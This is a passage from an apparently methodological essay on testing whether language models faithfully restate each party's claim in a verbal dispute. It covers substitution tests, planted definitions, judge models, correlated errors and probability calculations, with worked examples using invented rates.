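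Some of the errors may not be due to the models, because a poster who didn't mark a reply may never have read it. Predicting a change of mind is also harder than recognising what someone already meant. But the verdicts also depended on how Chen and colleagues asked the question, which should worry anyone using them. All eight models became less likely to rate the reply as having worked when they predicted the poster's reaction as outside observers instead of playing the poster.

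Wording can also change a model's verdict. *Framing the Narrative* (2026) gave ten models pairs of political questions that differed only in a contested term. Changing the term reversed which side the model supported in 16.9% of comparisons for open-weight models and 4.2% for the three closed ones. These rates may not apply to a model playing a party, because the models tested were giving their own positions. But a restatement also replaces a contested term. A model playing Ana might reject "said something it knew would leave buyers with a false belief" because it sounds milder than "lied", although it says what she meant. Showing the model two wordings of the same restatement would help detect this.

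### When the same model restates and judges

Suppose a model restates Ana's claim, taking "lied" in its usual sense. Someone then tells the same model to play Ana and asks whether the restatement is what she meant. It interprets her sentence the same way again and answers yes. This only shows that the model is consistent, so it isn't evidence that Ana would endorse the restatement.

Say that a model restates 100 claims, 70 faithfully and 30 in the wrong sense. The table compares three stand-ins, with invented numbers.

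| Stand-in | Faithful ones accepted | Wrong ones accepted | Share of accepted ones that are faithful |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The same model | 70 of 70 | 30 of 30 | 70% |
| Another model with many of the same misreadings | 60 of 70 | 20 of 30 | 75% |
| A stand-in with mostly different misreadings | 60 of 70 | 5 of 30 | 92% |

The same model's approval leaves us where we started, and another model's may not help much. Chen and colleagues found that their eight models, which came from several companies, agreed with one another considerably more than any of them agreed with people. For their own labelling of the posts and replies, they chose a model that wasn't among the eight, to avoid this kind of circularity. That is a sensible minimum here too, but several precautions can make the stand-in more independent:

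- Keep some of the party's remarks from the restating model and give them only to the stand-in.
- Have the stand-in answer test cases as the party before it sees any restatement.
- Require a quotation from the party for each verdict, and allow "can't say" when there isn't one.
- Include decoys, especially one in the usual sense of the word.
- Ask the stand-in both to play the party and to predict the party's answer, and treat a difference as unresolved.

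When there are few remarks, holding some back for the check may deprive the restating model of one it needs to get the meaning right. If only one remark is informative, it is probably better to give it to the restating model and ask a person to check the result.

These precautions don't show how often a stand-in is right. To find out, someone has to test stand-ins on parties who can be asked. Suppose 50 living people each judge two restatements of one of their own claims, one faithful and one a decoy, and each person accepts the faithful one and rejects the decoy. The stand-ins then judge the same restatements without seeing those answers. The results below are also invented.

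| Stand-in | Accepts what the party accepted | Accepts what the party rejected | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model told only which side the party is on | 44 of 50 | 36 of 50 | 1.2 |
| Other people on the party's side | 40 of 50 | 30 of 50 | 1.3 |
| Model given the party's other remarks | 41 of 50 | 18 of 50 | 2.3 |

The first row is a baseline like Peng and colleagues' demographic one. If the model did no better with the party's remarks, it would be simulating a typical member of the party's group rather than the party. Here it does better, but the average could still hide failures for some people. Suppose ten of the 50 people, like Ana, use the disputed word in an unusual way, and 9 of the 18 wrong acceptances are in their cases. The model then accepts 90% of the decoys for them and only about 23% for everyone else. People with unusual uses need a separate row, and the test has to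 include enough of them to make that row informative.

The living people should also resemble the absent party as closely as possible. If a dead author left three letters, the stand-in model should get only about that much text from each living person. Even then, a model that does well with people writing in 2026 may do worse with someone from 1907, who may have used ordinary words with slightly different meanings.

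## Detecting a model's own reading in place of a party's

When Ana or a stand-in rejects a restatement, we learn that it is wrong, but not why the model got it wrong. The cause matters because a model that misreads Ana out of habit will probably misread her next claim in the same way. A checker can look for these habits by changing the model's input and seeing how its restatements change.

### Five ways to replace a party's meaning

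Each sentence below is a bad restatement of "I'm fairly sure the firm lied about the battery."

| What the model does | Example | What has changed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| It takes the commonest sense of the word. | "I'm fairly sure the firm said something about the battery that it believed was false." | This is Ben's sense of "lied", and most people's. |
| It gives the party the typical view of their camp. | "I'm fairly sure the firm said something about the battery that it knew would leave buyers with a false belief, because big companies put profit first." | Many critics of advertising think this, but Ana never said it. |
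| It strengthens a weak position. | "The firm said something about the battery that it knew would leave buyers with a false belief, as its own test settings prove." | Ana was only fairly sure, and she offered no proof. |
| It settles something the party left open. | "I'm fairly sure the firm said something about the battery in order to leave buyers with a false belief." | Ana hasn't said whether the firm wanted to mislead anyone. |
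| It favours the side it agrees with. | "I'm fairly sure the firm's battery figure disappointed some buyers." | A model that agrees with Ben has given Ana a charge that is easy to dismiss. |

All five sentences are fluent and avoid the banned words, so nothing in them prompts a reader to go back to what Ana said, as a clumsy restatement would. Models also write fluently when the evidence doesn't support any one reading. *What Did They Mean?* (2026) tested how models interpret ambiguous situations in dating, teaching, workplaces and friendships, and found that they overwhelmingly resolved the ambiguity instead of preserving it. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) calls it "ambiguity collapse" when a model picks one meaning for a word that has several legitimate ones.

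The same bad sentence can have different causes. A model might write that the firm "believed" its figure was false because that is the most common sense of "lied", because most of the firm's critics use the word that way, or because the model is biased toward Ben's side. A checker has to change one thing at a time to find out which.

### When the majority view replaces the others

Some of the clearest evidence that models understate the variety of opinion within a group comes from older models. In *ChatGPT is not A Man but Das Man*, Li, Li and Qiu (2025) asked GPT-4 and three sizes of Llama 3.1 two questions from a 2020 survey of American voters, one about abortion and one about unauthorised immigrants. ("Das Man" is Heidegger's term for the anonymous crowd.) The models answered as 395 kinds of people, each with a particular sex, race, education and religion. For each group, Li and colleagues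 calculated the variation ratio, the share of answers that differ from the most common one.

On the abortion question, over 95% of the survey's respondents gave the same answer in 40% of the groups. GPT-4 and the largest Llama model were that uniform in 80% of the groups. On immigration, the survey figure was 30%, while GPT-4 and the two larger Llama models were close to 100%. The two smaller Llama models were near the survey figure on abortion, at 40% and 30%, but Li and colleagues still found these models' answers less varied overall.

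The real difference may be larger than the measured one. The survey had 6,475 respondents, an average of about 16 per group, so some groups must have been tiny, and a group with only one respondent always shows full agreement.

Li and colleagues suggest that models do this because training rewards accurate predictions. Suppose a share pᵢ of a group holds view i, and the model gives that view with probability qᵢ. The chance that its answer matches a random member's view is

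U = Σ pᵢqᵢ ≤ p₁

where p₁ is the share holding the most common view. U is highest when the model always gives that view. Take the 100 customers from the discussion of stand-ins, 80 of whom use "lied" in the usual sense and 20 as Ana does. A model that gives everyone the usual sense is right 80% of the time. One that assigns the two senses at random in the correct proportions is right only 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²). The more accurate model is wrong about Ana every time.

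This explanation is plausible, but Li and colleagues didn't vary the training to test it, and unrepresentative training text could also contribute. The models date from 2023 and 2024, but scores for minority opinions were also lower in the study of deliberation summaries, which included newer models.

The view a model attributed to a group also depended on how much detail the prompt included. When the prompt gave a person's sex, race and education, GPT-4 and the largest Llama model mostly answered that a woman should always be able to obtain an abortion. When the prompt added religion, their most common answer changed to allowing abortion only after rape or incest or when the woman's life is in danger. A prompt asking a model to restate Ana's claim should therefore leave out personal details about her that are irrelevant to the claim.

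A model can also replace a moderate view with a more partisan one. In *When Bigger Isn't Better* (2026), models including the older Qwen2.5 family summarised equal numbers of left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning news articles. Centrist summaries should have made up about a third of the total, but their share ranged from 4.1% to 22.3%. A restatement could similarly turn the view of a party who partly agrees with both sides into a purer version of one side's view.

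### What changes when a model only edits or summarises

A model restating Ana's view has her own words, so it doesn't have to guess her opinion from her group. But models also change meaning when they have the whole text and a narrow instruction.

In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) gave 86 student essays about self-driving cars, along with an expert's feedback, to GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku. One student had concluded that the benefits did not outweigh the drawbacks and that "perhaps America is not ready". When asked only to correct the grammar, Claude Haiku reversed the comparison, removed "perhaps" and added that the country should wait until it could introduce the cars efficiently.

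Abdulhai and colleagues mainly measured change with embeddings, which respond to wording as well as meaning, so it's unclear how often edits changed a conclusion. Their finding that neutral essays became 68.9% more common comes from a separate trial, in which people wrote about money and happiness with help from GPT-4o mini. It applies to people who had the model write much of their essay, who may have had weaker opinions to begin with.

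In *From 'May' to 'Is'*, Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026) had models paraphrase single sentences from scientific papers and radiology reports, or rewrite them for the public. GPT-5.4 mini then judged which version sounded more certain. Its judgments agreed with the average human rating at least as well as a typical individual rater's did, though the raters often disagreed with one another.

Five mostly small models changed the certainty of 37.5% to 64% of the scientific sentences they paraphrased. They did worse when rewriting those sentences as news, and Claude Opus 4.7, a larger model, still changed 55.7%. Most models raised certainty more often than they lowered it, but GPT-5.4 did the opposite in its news rewrites. Hedged claims were especially prone to change. Four of the five models raised the certainty of between half and three-quarters of the scientific sentences that sounded least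 certain, so a model restating Ana's "fairly sure" may make it sound more certain.

Telling the models to preserve meaning, avoid unsupported content and keep the same certainty reduced the share of paraphrases with changes from 50.6% to 40.1%. The remaining increases and decreases roughly balanced, so a checker who looked only at the average change would think the problem had gone, even though two in five paraphrases were still wrong.

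Models may also broaden a claim. *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) tested ten models released up to early 2025. Of 100 medical abstracts, 20 contained broad conclusions. ChatGPT-4o's summaries of them contained broad conclusions in 65 cases, and in 80 when the prompt asked it to avoid inaccuracies. The study counted even a change from past to present tense as broadening, so some cases are mild. Claude models showed no statistically clear increase.

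Other summaries weaken a position instead. In *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias* (2026), summaries toned down the support in 41.2% of 835 articles that favoured Republicans. In *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content* (2025), GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama models changed the framing in about 15% of summaries. A restatement could make Ana sound both more certain and less critical, as in "The firm's figure gave buyers the wrong idea."

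These changes can build up if each round of banning starts from the previous restatement. When Claude Haiku 4.5 repeatedly paraphrased its own versions of radiology sentences, the share that sounded more certain than the original rose from 20% after one round to 40% after five. In *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (2026), leading models including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 damaged an average of 25% of a document's content over 20 interactions. Each new restatement should start from Ana's original words.

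### Planting an unusual definition

A checker can test whether a model falls back on the most common sense of a word by adding a definition nobody would guess to a party's text, then seeing whether the restatement keeps it. For example, the checker could add to Ana's charge, "When I say someone lied, I mean they said it without checking."

In a faithful restatement, the accusation would be that the firm published a battery figure it hadn't checked. The model fails if it writes that the firm believed the figure was false. It also fails if it blends the two senses and writes that the firm published a *false* figure without checking it. As a control, the model should also restate the text with the planted sentence removed, and the unusual meaning should disappear.

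Some models follow a stated definition less reliably than GPT-6-astra. In the tests by Wu and Xiao, GPT-5.6-terra did so on 95.0% of items and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash on 63.0%. On real contracts, which were harder, GPT-5.6-terra corrected 163 of its 320 errors when shown the relevant definition, but it also got 83 questions wrong that it had previously answered correctly. Faulty questions may explain some of this.

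A harder version of the test adds ordinary uses of the word after the definition, since Ben will use "lied" in his own sense when he replies to Ana. In *Lexical Redefinition Reveals Context-Sensitive Instruction Following*, Goworek and Dubossarsky (2026) told Qwen2.5-14B, an older open model, to interpret one word as another, such as "mouse" as "letter". The model became much more likely to use "mouse" to complete a sentence about posting a stamped envelope. Adding a sentence about a real mouse between the instruction and the sentence to be completed weakened the effect, and adding one about a real letter reversed it. Ben's ordinary use of "lied" could likewise weaken the effect of Ana's definition on the model.

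Because Ana has given examples instead of a definition, the checker should also plant an example. The added remark could be, "My dentist lied about the filling. She hadn't looked at the X-ray, though she turned out to be right." If a model handles the planted definition but misses this example, it can use an explanation but may not be able to work out Ana's meaning from her remark about the landlord.

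### Swapping names, order and explanations

If a party's words are clear, the name attached to them shouldn't change the restatement. A checker can have the model restate Ana's words under her name and under Ben's, placing them first in one version and second in another. The checker can then replace the names with "consumer campaigner" and "advertising executive", and swap those descriptions, to test whether the model relies on the typical views of each group. The model fails if, for example, "knew" becomes "should have known" when the words are attributed to the executive. The test needs clear texts because, when a text is unclear, a description of the speaker can be legitimate evidence of how they use a word.

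The effect of speaking order is worth testing separately. *Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries* (2025) found that whether a summary of a European Parliament debate included a speaker depended partly on when they spoke, their language and their political group.

The model should also restate Ana's claim with and without Ben's text in the prompt. It fails if adding Ben's text moves the restatement's meaning closer to his view or further from it. In *Measuring Model-Specific Alignment Drift in LLM-Based Opinion Dynamics* (2026), models played people with opposing views in a simulated discussion. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 abandoned their assigned views under pressure from the others, while GPT-4.1 kept the two sides apart and made one of them more extreme. Arguing in a role is different from restating a claim, but similar shifts could occur in restatements, so it makes sense to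 write each party's restatement in a separate conversation.

Swapping the parties' *explanations*, the test suggested earlier for judge models, should also swap the senses of "lied" in their restatements. If it doesn't, the model fails the test.

In *Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?*, Mishra, Gupta and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test with the codebooks that political scientists use to sort texts. They moved each definition to a different label, so that "rally" might have the definition of a march. On reports of American protests, Mistral-7B followed the new definitions for 10.8% of texts and the original meanings for 55.8%. It also followed the original meanings more often on two other sets of political texts. Extra training on human-labelled texts improved the ordinary accuracy of Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, but also made them follow the original meanings even more.

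Both are small, older models, and stronger ones probably do better. But the result shows why the swap is necessary, because a model can get the right answer without using the definition when that definition matches the usual meaning of its label.

### Checking which side the errors help

To compare error rates, a checker needs claims from both sides whose meanings are already known. Suppose a model misreads 24 of 100 claims from people on Ana's side and 10 of 100 from people on Ben's. The difference is 14 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of about 4 to 24, which excludes zero, so the model fails. With only 20 claims from each side, a difference of 5 errors to 2 could easily be due to chance.

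In related tasks, models have made more errors with one side's views than another's. The browser summaries neutralised pro-Republican articles more often than anti-Republican ones, and Claude models' summaries of European Parliament debates covered left-of-centre speeches more completely than others. These gaps don't show that the models agreed with one side. Restatements of Ana's side might also contain more errors just because more people on that side use "lied" in an unusual way.

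To test whether a model's errors favour the side it agrees with, the checker can ask for the model's own view of each dispute in a separate conversation. Wording can change the answer, so the checker should ask in several ways and leave out disputes where the model's view isn't stable. Suppose 30 errors remain, each from a different dispute, and 22 favour the side the model agrees with. If errors were equally likely to favour either side, 22 or more would favour that side less than 1% of the time, so the model fails the test.

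The model may agree with the side that uses the word in its most familiar sense. The sample should therefore also include disputes in which the model agrees with the side that uses a less familiar sense. If its errors in those disputes still favour the familiar sense, agreement probably isn't the cause.

Belem and colleagues tried something similar with scientific claims and found no meaningful correlation between whether a model believed a claim and whether its paraphrase made the claim sound more certain. That counts against the idea that models strengthen whatever they believe. But scientific findings don't have two opposing parties, so a model might still favour one side in a dispute like Ana and Ben's.

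### Comparing samples and models

Another test is to ask the same model for ten restatements and several other models for one each. If in some restatements the firm "knew" buyers would be wrong and in others it "believed" its figure was false, the model fails, because its reading of Ana's words isn't stable.

Agreement among a model's repeated answers is much weaker evidence. DeepSeek V4 Flash got 229 of Wu and Xiao's questions about invented vocabularies wrong when it had no definitions. On 93 of them, it repeated the same mistake in all ten further answers. A majority vote left 62% of the errors uncorrected, and 65% of those on common words with a new meaning. For those words, the model's stated confidence distinguished right answers from wrong ones no better than chance.

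Other models often make the same mistakes. DeepSeek V4 Flash missed 78% of the questions that GPT-6-astra missed, compared with the 29% expected if their errors were independent. Some of this overlap may come from hard questions or faulty answer keys, but agreement among five models about Ana's claim still isn't five independent pieces of evidence.

Making the output less random doesn't solve the problem. Peters and Chin-Yee found fewer broad conclusions at the least random setting, but Belem and colleagues found more changes in certainty.

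### Requiring a quotation for each clause

The model can also quote the party's words in support of each clause. Here it has added a motive to Ana's claim:

| Clause | Quotation from Ana | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "I'm fairly sure" | "I'm fairly sure" | Supported |
| "the firm said something about the battery" | "the ten hours" | Supported by the context |
| "that it knew would leave buyers with a false belief" | "They knew people would get the wrong idea." | Supported |
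| "in order to sell more" | "the firm lied" | Not supported |

A clause fails if it has no quotation, if it quotes Ben instead of Ana, or if the quotation doesn't support it. It also fails if its only support is the disputed word, because the model could defend any sense of "lied" by quoting "lied". A program can confirm that each quotation appears in Ana's text, but a person has to judge whether it supports the clause.

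This test catches additions more easily than omissions. If the restatement leaves out "I'm fairly sure", each remaining clause can still be matched to a good quotation. The checker should therefore also go through Ana's remarks and mark where the restatement reflects each relevant one. The checker should also compare the connections between remarks, since a restatement could keep everything Ana said about the firm but drop a "because" that links two of her points. In *Voice Under Revision* (2026), models rewriting personal stories used fewer words that link causes to effects, even when the prompt asked them to preserve the writer's voice.

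### The objection from charity

Someone could object that these tests require a model to interpret Ana without using any of its own beliefs, which no interpreter can do. The philosopher Donald Davidson argued that we can't work out what people mean without assuming something about what they believe, or vice versa. His solution was a principle of charity, which requires us to interpret people as mostly right by our own standards.

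*On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme* (1974) describes a companion who sees a ketch sail past and calls it a handsome yawl. (Both are two-masted sailing boats, with the smaller mast in different places.) The companion may have mistaken one boat for the other. But if he had a good view, he more likely uses the word "yawl" differently. We can reach that conclusion only by relying on our own belief that the boat is a ketch.

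A model restating Ana's claim likewise has to rely on beliefs about batteries, adverts and buyers. If every interpretation depends on the interpreter's beliefs, it seems unfair to fault the model for supplying its own reading.

But not every belief the model uses affects the dispute. It has to assume that batteries run down and that buyers read adverts, which Ana and Ben would both accept. The assumption that people lie only when they say something they believe is false, however, decides the question that divides them. It also conflicts with Ana's remark that her landlord lied by telling her something true about the paint. A charitable reading of Ana uses her sense of the word, since Ben's would make her contradict herself within two sentences. Like the companion with the yawl, she probably uses the word differently.

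Davidson's principle doesn't justify strengthening Ana's position either. Under it, the interpreter assumes that she is right about most ordinary matters, but doesn't give her better evidence or more certainty than she has. Presenting the best version of someone's argument is a different kind of charity.

A defender of the objection could correctly reply that finding a contradiction also takes interpretation, since Ana's remark conflicts with Ben's sense only if she uses "true" as other people do. But nothing suggests that she and Ben use the word differently. If they did, "true" could go on the ban list too.

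The bigger difficulty is that a party may have said very little. What the model should write depends on which readings the party's words exclude:

| What Ana has said about lying | What her words exclude | What the model should write |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The charge, the remark about her landlord, and "I don't care whether they believed the ten hours. They knew people would get the wrong idea." | Ben's sense, and a restatement without "knew" | One restatement in her sense |
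| The charge and "They knew people would get the wrong idea." | Very little for certain | Her sense as the likelier reading, with Ben's as an alternative |
| Only the charge | Almost nothing | Both senses, each labelled as a possible reading |

In the middle row, Ana may be explaining what she means by "lied", or adding a complaint about a firm that also disbelieved its own figure. Her words fit the first interpretation better but don't contradict the second.

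If Ana has made only the charge that someone lied, the distinction between necessary background and a reading her words contradict no longer helps, because she has said nothing else that could contradict a reading. The usual sense of "lied" is then the best single guess at what she meant, but it is still a guess. *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests* (2025) proposes that a model give several answers to an ambiguous request and state the interpretation behind each. A restatement would likewise give both senses of "lied" and say that her words don't show which one she meant.

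A checker can test whether a model does this by removing Ana's remarks one at a time. As the evidence disappears, the model should start to offer alternatives. It fails if it still gives a single unqualified restatement when only the charge is left, even if that restatement happens to be right.

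## Combining the checks into a verdict on the dispute

Ana and Ben's dispute is partly verbal, but one bad restatement can make it look wholly verbal or wholly substantive. The checks therefore have to come before anyone compares the two sides.

### How a wrong restatement changes the diagnosis

Suppose the model restates Ana's claim as "the firm said something it believed was false". Ben denies that, so the whole dispute looks substantive. If the model instead writes "the figure did not match ordinary use", Ben agrees, and the whole dispute looks verbal. The table includes some less obvious errors.

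| Error | What Ana and Ben then seem to disagree about | Apparent diagnosis |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | Whether the firm knew that buyers would be wrong | Partly verbal |
| Ana gets Ben's sense: "The firm said something it believed was false." | Whether the firm believed its figure | Wholly substantive |
| Ana's charge shrinks: "The figure did not match ordinary use." | Nothing | Wholly verbal |
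| Ben gets Ana's sense: "The firm said nothing that it knew would leave buyers with a false belief." | Whether the firm knew | Wholly substantive |
| Ana's charge gains a motive: "The firm wanted buyers to be wrong." | What the firm wanted, as well as what it knew | Partly verbal, with an issue Ana never raised |
| Ana's claim loses "fairly sure" | Whether the firm knew, with Ana sounding certain | Partly verbal |

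If a restatement gives both parties the same sense of the word, the dispute looks substantive, because one side then asserts what the other denies. If it drops part of a claim, the dispute tends to look verbal, because a weaker claim is easier to accept. So a verdict of "wholly substantive" is worth rechecking for a change in one side's sense of the word, and a verdict of "wholly verbal" for missing content.

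These mistakes have different consequences. If the restatement gives Ana's claim Ben's sense of the word, someone will search the firm's emails for signs that it disbelieved its own figure. If they find none, Ana will seem to have been wrong, though she never claimed that the firm disbelieved it. If the restatement weakens her charge, everyone will stop arguing and nobody will read the emails. If it gives Ben's claim Ana's sense, people will investigate the right question but expect the answer to settle the whole dispute, although Ben would still say that the firm didn't lie even if it knew.

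In related work, summaries have erred towards agreement. *Faithful Summarisation under Disagreement via Belief-Level Aggregation* (2026) warns that models summarising conflicting studies may suggest a consensus that doesn't exist. *Evaluating LLM-Driven Summarisation of Parliamentary Debates with Computational Argumentation* (2026) scored how acceptable policy proposals appeared in different summaries. One proposal scored 0.89 in a Claude Haiku model's summary, which suggested general approval, and 0.54 in a Claude Sonnet model's, which suggested a more even debate. The researchers chose this proposal because its scores varied most, so the usual gap is smaller.

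### The order of work

It makes sense to start with the cheapest checks, so that nobody asks Ana to read a sentence that a program could have rejected.

| Step | What to do after a failure |
| --- | --- |
| 1. Ban check | Have the model try again from the party's original words. |
| 2. Automatic screen | Have a person read the clause that the judge model objected to. |
| 3. Substitution and test cases | Find out which condition made the prediction fail, and revise it. |
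| 4. Endorsement by both parties, separately | Use the party's edit or reason in the next attempt. |
| 5. Search for a residual dispute | Don't start until both restatements have passed. |

The parties should answer the test cases before they see any restatement, which they can do in the same session as the endorsement.

Only the ban check should reject a restatement automatically. Fanshawe, Nicholson and colleagues (2024), in *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests*, point out that when patients get a second test only after a positive first result, a poor first test limits the whole sequence, however good the second one is. Similarly, automatic rejection based on a similarity score that ranks the usual sense of "lied" higher would discard the faithful restatement before Ana could see it.

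A confident pass shouldn't end the process either, although the system in *Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) does stop once a judge model's confidence is high enough. A small model compares two texts, a stronger one takes over if the first model's confidence is too low, and the system gives no verdict if the strongest model's confidence is also too low. In tests on pairs of summaries, with a target of 90% agreement with people, the system gave a verdict on 55.7% of pairs and reached the target in 90.8% of 1,000 trials. GPT-4 Turbo never reached it when used to judge every pair.

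Allowing "no verdict" clearly helped, and checks on restatements need the same option. But Jung and colleagues set their confidence thresholds using human judgements of similar texts. A judge may be very confident about the usual sense of "lied", and few such texts would resemble Ana's. Passing a restatement should therefore only move the sentence to the next step.

Adding a different kind of automatic judge may not help much. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that language models and decision models tended to make mistakes on the same items, so using one after the other helped little.

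### Searching for the residual dispute

Once both restatements have passed, the simplest search is to ask each party whether the *other* party's claim is true.

| Does Ben accept Ana's claim? | Does Ana accept Ben's claim? | Provisional diagnosis |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Yes | Yes | Wholly verbal, if a wider search finds nothing |
| No | Yes | Partly verbal |
| Yes | No | Partly verbal |
| No | No | Wholly substantive if both use the word in the same sense, otherwise partly verbal |

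Ben would answer no and Ana would answer yes, so their dispute is partly verbal, unless they mean different things by "knew". In that case, they need to ban that word too and restate their claims again.

If both answer yes, the search for a remaining disagreement has to continue, because that disagreement need not be about either restatement. If the parties can state a nonverbal disagreement without the word, Chalmers counts that as strong evidence that the dispute was partly substantive. If they can't, he calls it just evidence, rather than strong evidence, that the dispute was wholly verbal, even after setting aside cases where the ban has left them without the words they need.

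Liu and colleagues' results support this caution. Even when models wrote questions for the simulated participants, the best untrained model found only 57.7% of the planted disagreements. In the real meetings, three models together found 87 distinct disagreements that participants confirmed, and the best of the three found 52.9% of them. If all three missed some disagreements, the best model's true share is lower. Disagreements between people who are already arguing may be easier to find.

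As a rough guide, suppose that half of the disputes that reach this step have a residual dispute, and that the search finds 58% of these without any false alarms. When it finds nothing, the probability that there is one anyway is

0.5 × 0.42 / (0.5 × 0.42 + 0.5) ≈ 0.30

A verdict of "wholly verbal" would then be wrong about 30% of the time, even with perfect restatements.

### What passing two checks is worth

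Restatements won't be perfect, and we can estimate how often one that passes is wrong. The rates here are invented. Suppose 80% of a model's restatements are faithful and the rest are substituted readings. A judge model passes 95% of the faithful ones and 40% of the substituted ones. The party then accepts 90% and 25%. For 1,000 restatements, this gives:

| Stage | Faithful | Substituted | Share faithful |
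| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The model writes them | 800 | 200 | 80% |
| The judge passes them | 760 | 80 | 90% |
| The party accepts them too | 684 | 20 | 97% |

As a formula, the last figure is

(0.8 × 0.95 × 0.90) / (0.8 × 0.95 × 0.90 + 0.2 × 0.40 × 0.25) = 0.684 / 0.704 ≈ 0.97

To find the probability that a restatement is faithful if it passes both checks, we divide the share of all restatements that are faithful and pass by the share that pass, whether faithful or substituted. This probability is 0.97 for each side. A diagnosis needs a faithful restatement from each side, so when both pass, the probability that both are faithful is 0.97 × 0.97, or about 0.94. But each restatement passes both checks only about 70% of the time, so both sides pass on the first attempt in about half of all disputes.

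The calculation assumes that if a substituted restatement fools the judge, it is no more likely than any other substituted restatement to fool the party. This is called conditional independence because it applies only to restatements already known to be substituted. The assumption is doubtful, since a fluent sentence that is almost right could easily fool both.

Suppose instead that the party accepts 60% of the substituted restatements that fooled the judge. Then 48 of the 80 pass instead of 20. The share of passing restatements that are faithful falls to 684/732, or about 0.93, and the probability that both sides' restatements are faithful falls to about 0.87.

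*Estimation of the sensitivity and specificity of two serum ELISAs*, which concerns tests for a disease in sheep, handles such cases by adding a covariance term. For substituted restatements,

P(both accept) = 0.40 × 0.25 + c

where c is 0 if the mistakes are independent, and 0.14 in the 60% case. It can't be much larger. The party accepts only 25% of all the substituted restatements, or 50 of the 200. Even if all 50 were among the 80 that fooled the judge, that would be 62.5%. So if the invented rates are right, 0.93 and 0.87 are close to the lowest figures that shared mistakes could produce. Fanshawe and colleagues recommend trying values across the possible range like this when nobody has measured the dependence.

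They also show how wrong it can be to assume that two checks are independent. In their example, a stool test detected nine of ten bowel cancers. If a repeat test were independent of the first, the two together should detect 99% of cancers. In fact, they detected only nine of the ten, because the second test missed the same cancer as the first. Ten cases are very few, and a judge model and a party differ more from each other than two runs of the same test do, but the example shows how a second check can add nothing.

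Among judge models, shared mistakes are well documented. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families decide whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. He compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people and estimated how many independent judges the panel was worth using

n_eff = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

where k is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between their errors. With k = 9 and φ = 0.391, the panel was worth only 2.18 judges. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, though independent judges of the same accuracy would almost never be unanimous and wrong. Kohli deliberately included many sentences that people disagreed about, so the panel might do better on clearer ones.

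*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports a similar result: ten open-weight judges provided about as much evidence as 3.5 independent ones. Differences in model family or prompt style didn't explain the shared errors. Using a judge from another family is still sensible, because *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that judges overrated less accurate models, especially models from the judge's own provider or family. But an answer from a party to the dispute is probably better evidence than verdicts from several extra judges.

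Multiplying the probabilities for Ana and Ben also assumes that mistakes on the two sides are independent, but this assumption matters much less. If each restatement is faithful with probability 0.97, the probability that both are faithful is at least 0.97 + 0.97 − 1 = 0.94, however the mistakes are related. The same calculation with the unrounded lower figure gives 0.87.

A bigger problem is that the 80% may not apply to Ana. If the model misreads half of the claims that use a word unusually, a restatement of such a claim that passes both checks has a 90% chance of being faithful, or 78% if the party accepts 60% of the unfaithful restatements that the judge passed. Later attempts can also start below 80%. In the first calculation, 296 restatements fail, and 116 of them (39%) are faithful. If the model only rewords one of these failures and keeps its interpretation of what the party meant,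 the new version starts at 39%. Passing both checks then raises that only to about 85%, even if the judge and the party consider the new wording afresh.

### Where the rates come from

To use real rates, a checker needs restatements that people have already identified as faithful or substituted. The judge's pass rates on these give two of the figures. The share of faithful restatements can then come from how many new ones the judge passes, but that raw pass rate needs correcting. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, use

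θ = (p + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)

where θ is the true share of good items, p is the share the judge passes, q₁ is the share of good items it passes, and q₀ is the share of bad items it rejects. The invented judge passes 84% of all restatements, with q₁ = 0.95 and q₀ = 0.60, so

θ = (0.84 + 0.60 − 1) / (0.60 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.44 / 0.55 = 0.80

The result also needs a margin of error. If the judge screened 1,000 new restatements, and its rates came from 100 restatements known to be faithful and 100 known to be substituted, the 95% interval from Lee and colleagues' method would be about 72% to 90%. In the case with shared mistakes, the probability that a restatement is faithful after both checks, estimated at 0.93, could then be from 0.90 to 0.97.

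*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) points out that the correction becomes unstable when the judge barely separates good items from bad. If the judge passed 90% of the substituted restatements, the correction's denominator would be 0.05. An error of one percentage point in the judge's overall pass rate would then change the estimate by 20 percentage points. A judge that poor should be left out of the calculation.

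### When the checks disagree

Suppose the judge gives Ana's restatement a low score, but Ana firmly endorses it. In the invented sample, the judge rejects 40 faithful restatements and 120 substituted ones. If the parties answer independently of the judge, they accept 36 of the 40 and 30 of the 120, so only 55% of the restatements that the judge rejects and the parties accept are faithful. That seems a good reason not to accept the restatement just because Ana endorses it.

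But those rates are averages. For people who use a word unusually, the judge might pass only 40% of faithful restatements and 80% of substituted ones. If half of the restatements are faithful, one that the judge rejects and the party accepts is faithful with probability

(0.5 × 0.6 × 0.90) / (0.5 × 0.6 × 0.90 + 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.25) ≈ 0.92

The decision depends on the judge's objection. If the objection is that the restatement uses the wrong sense of "lied", Ana's endorsement should override it, provided she has rejected decoys that use other senses. If the objection is that "fairly sure" is missing, she may have overlooked the omission, so someone should ask her about that clause.

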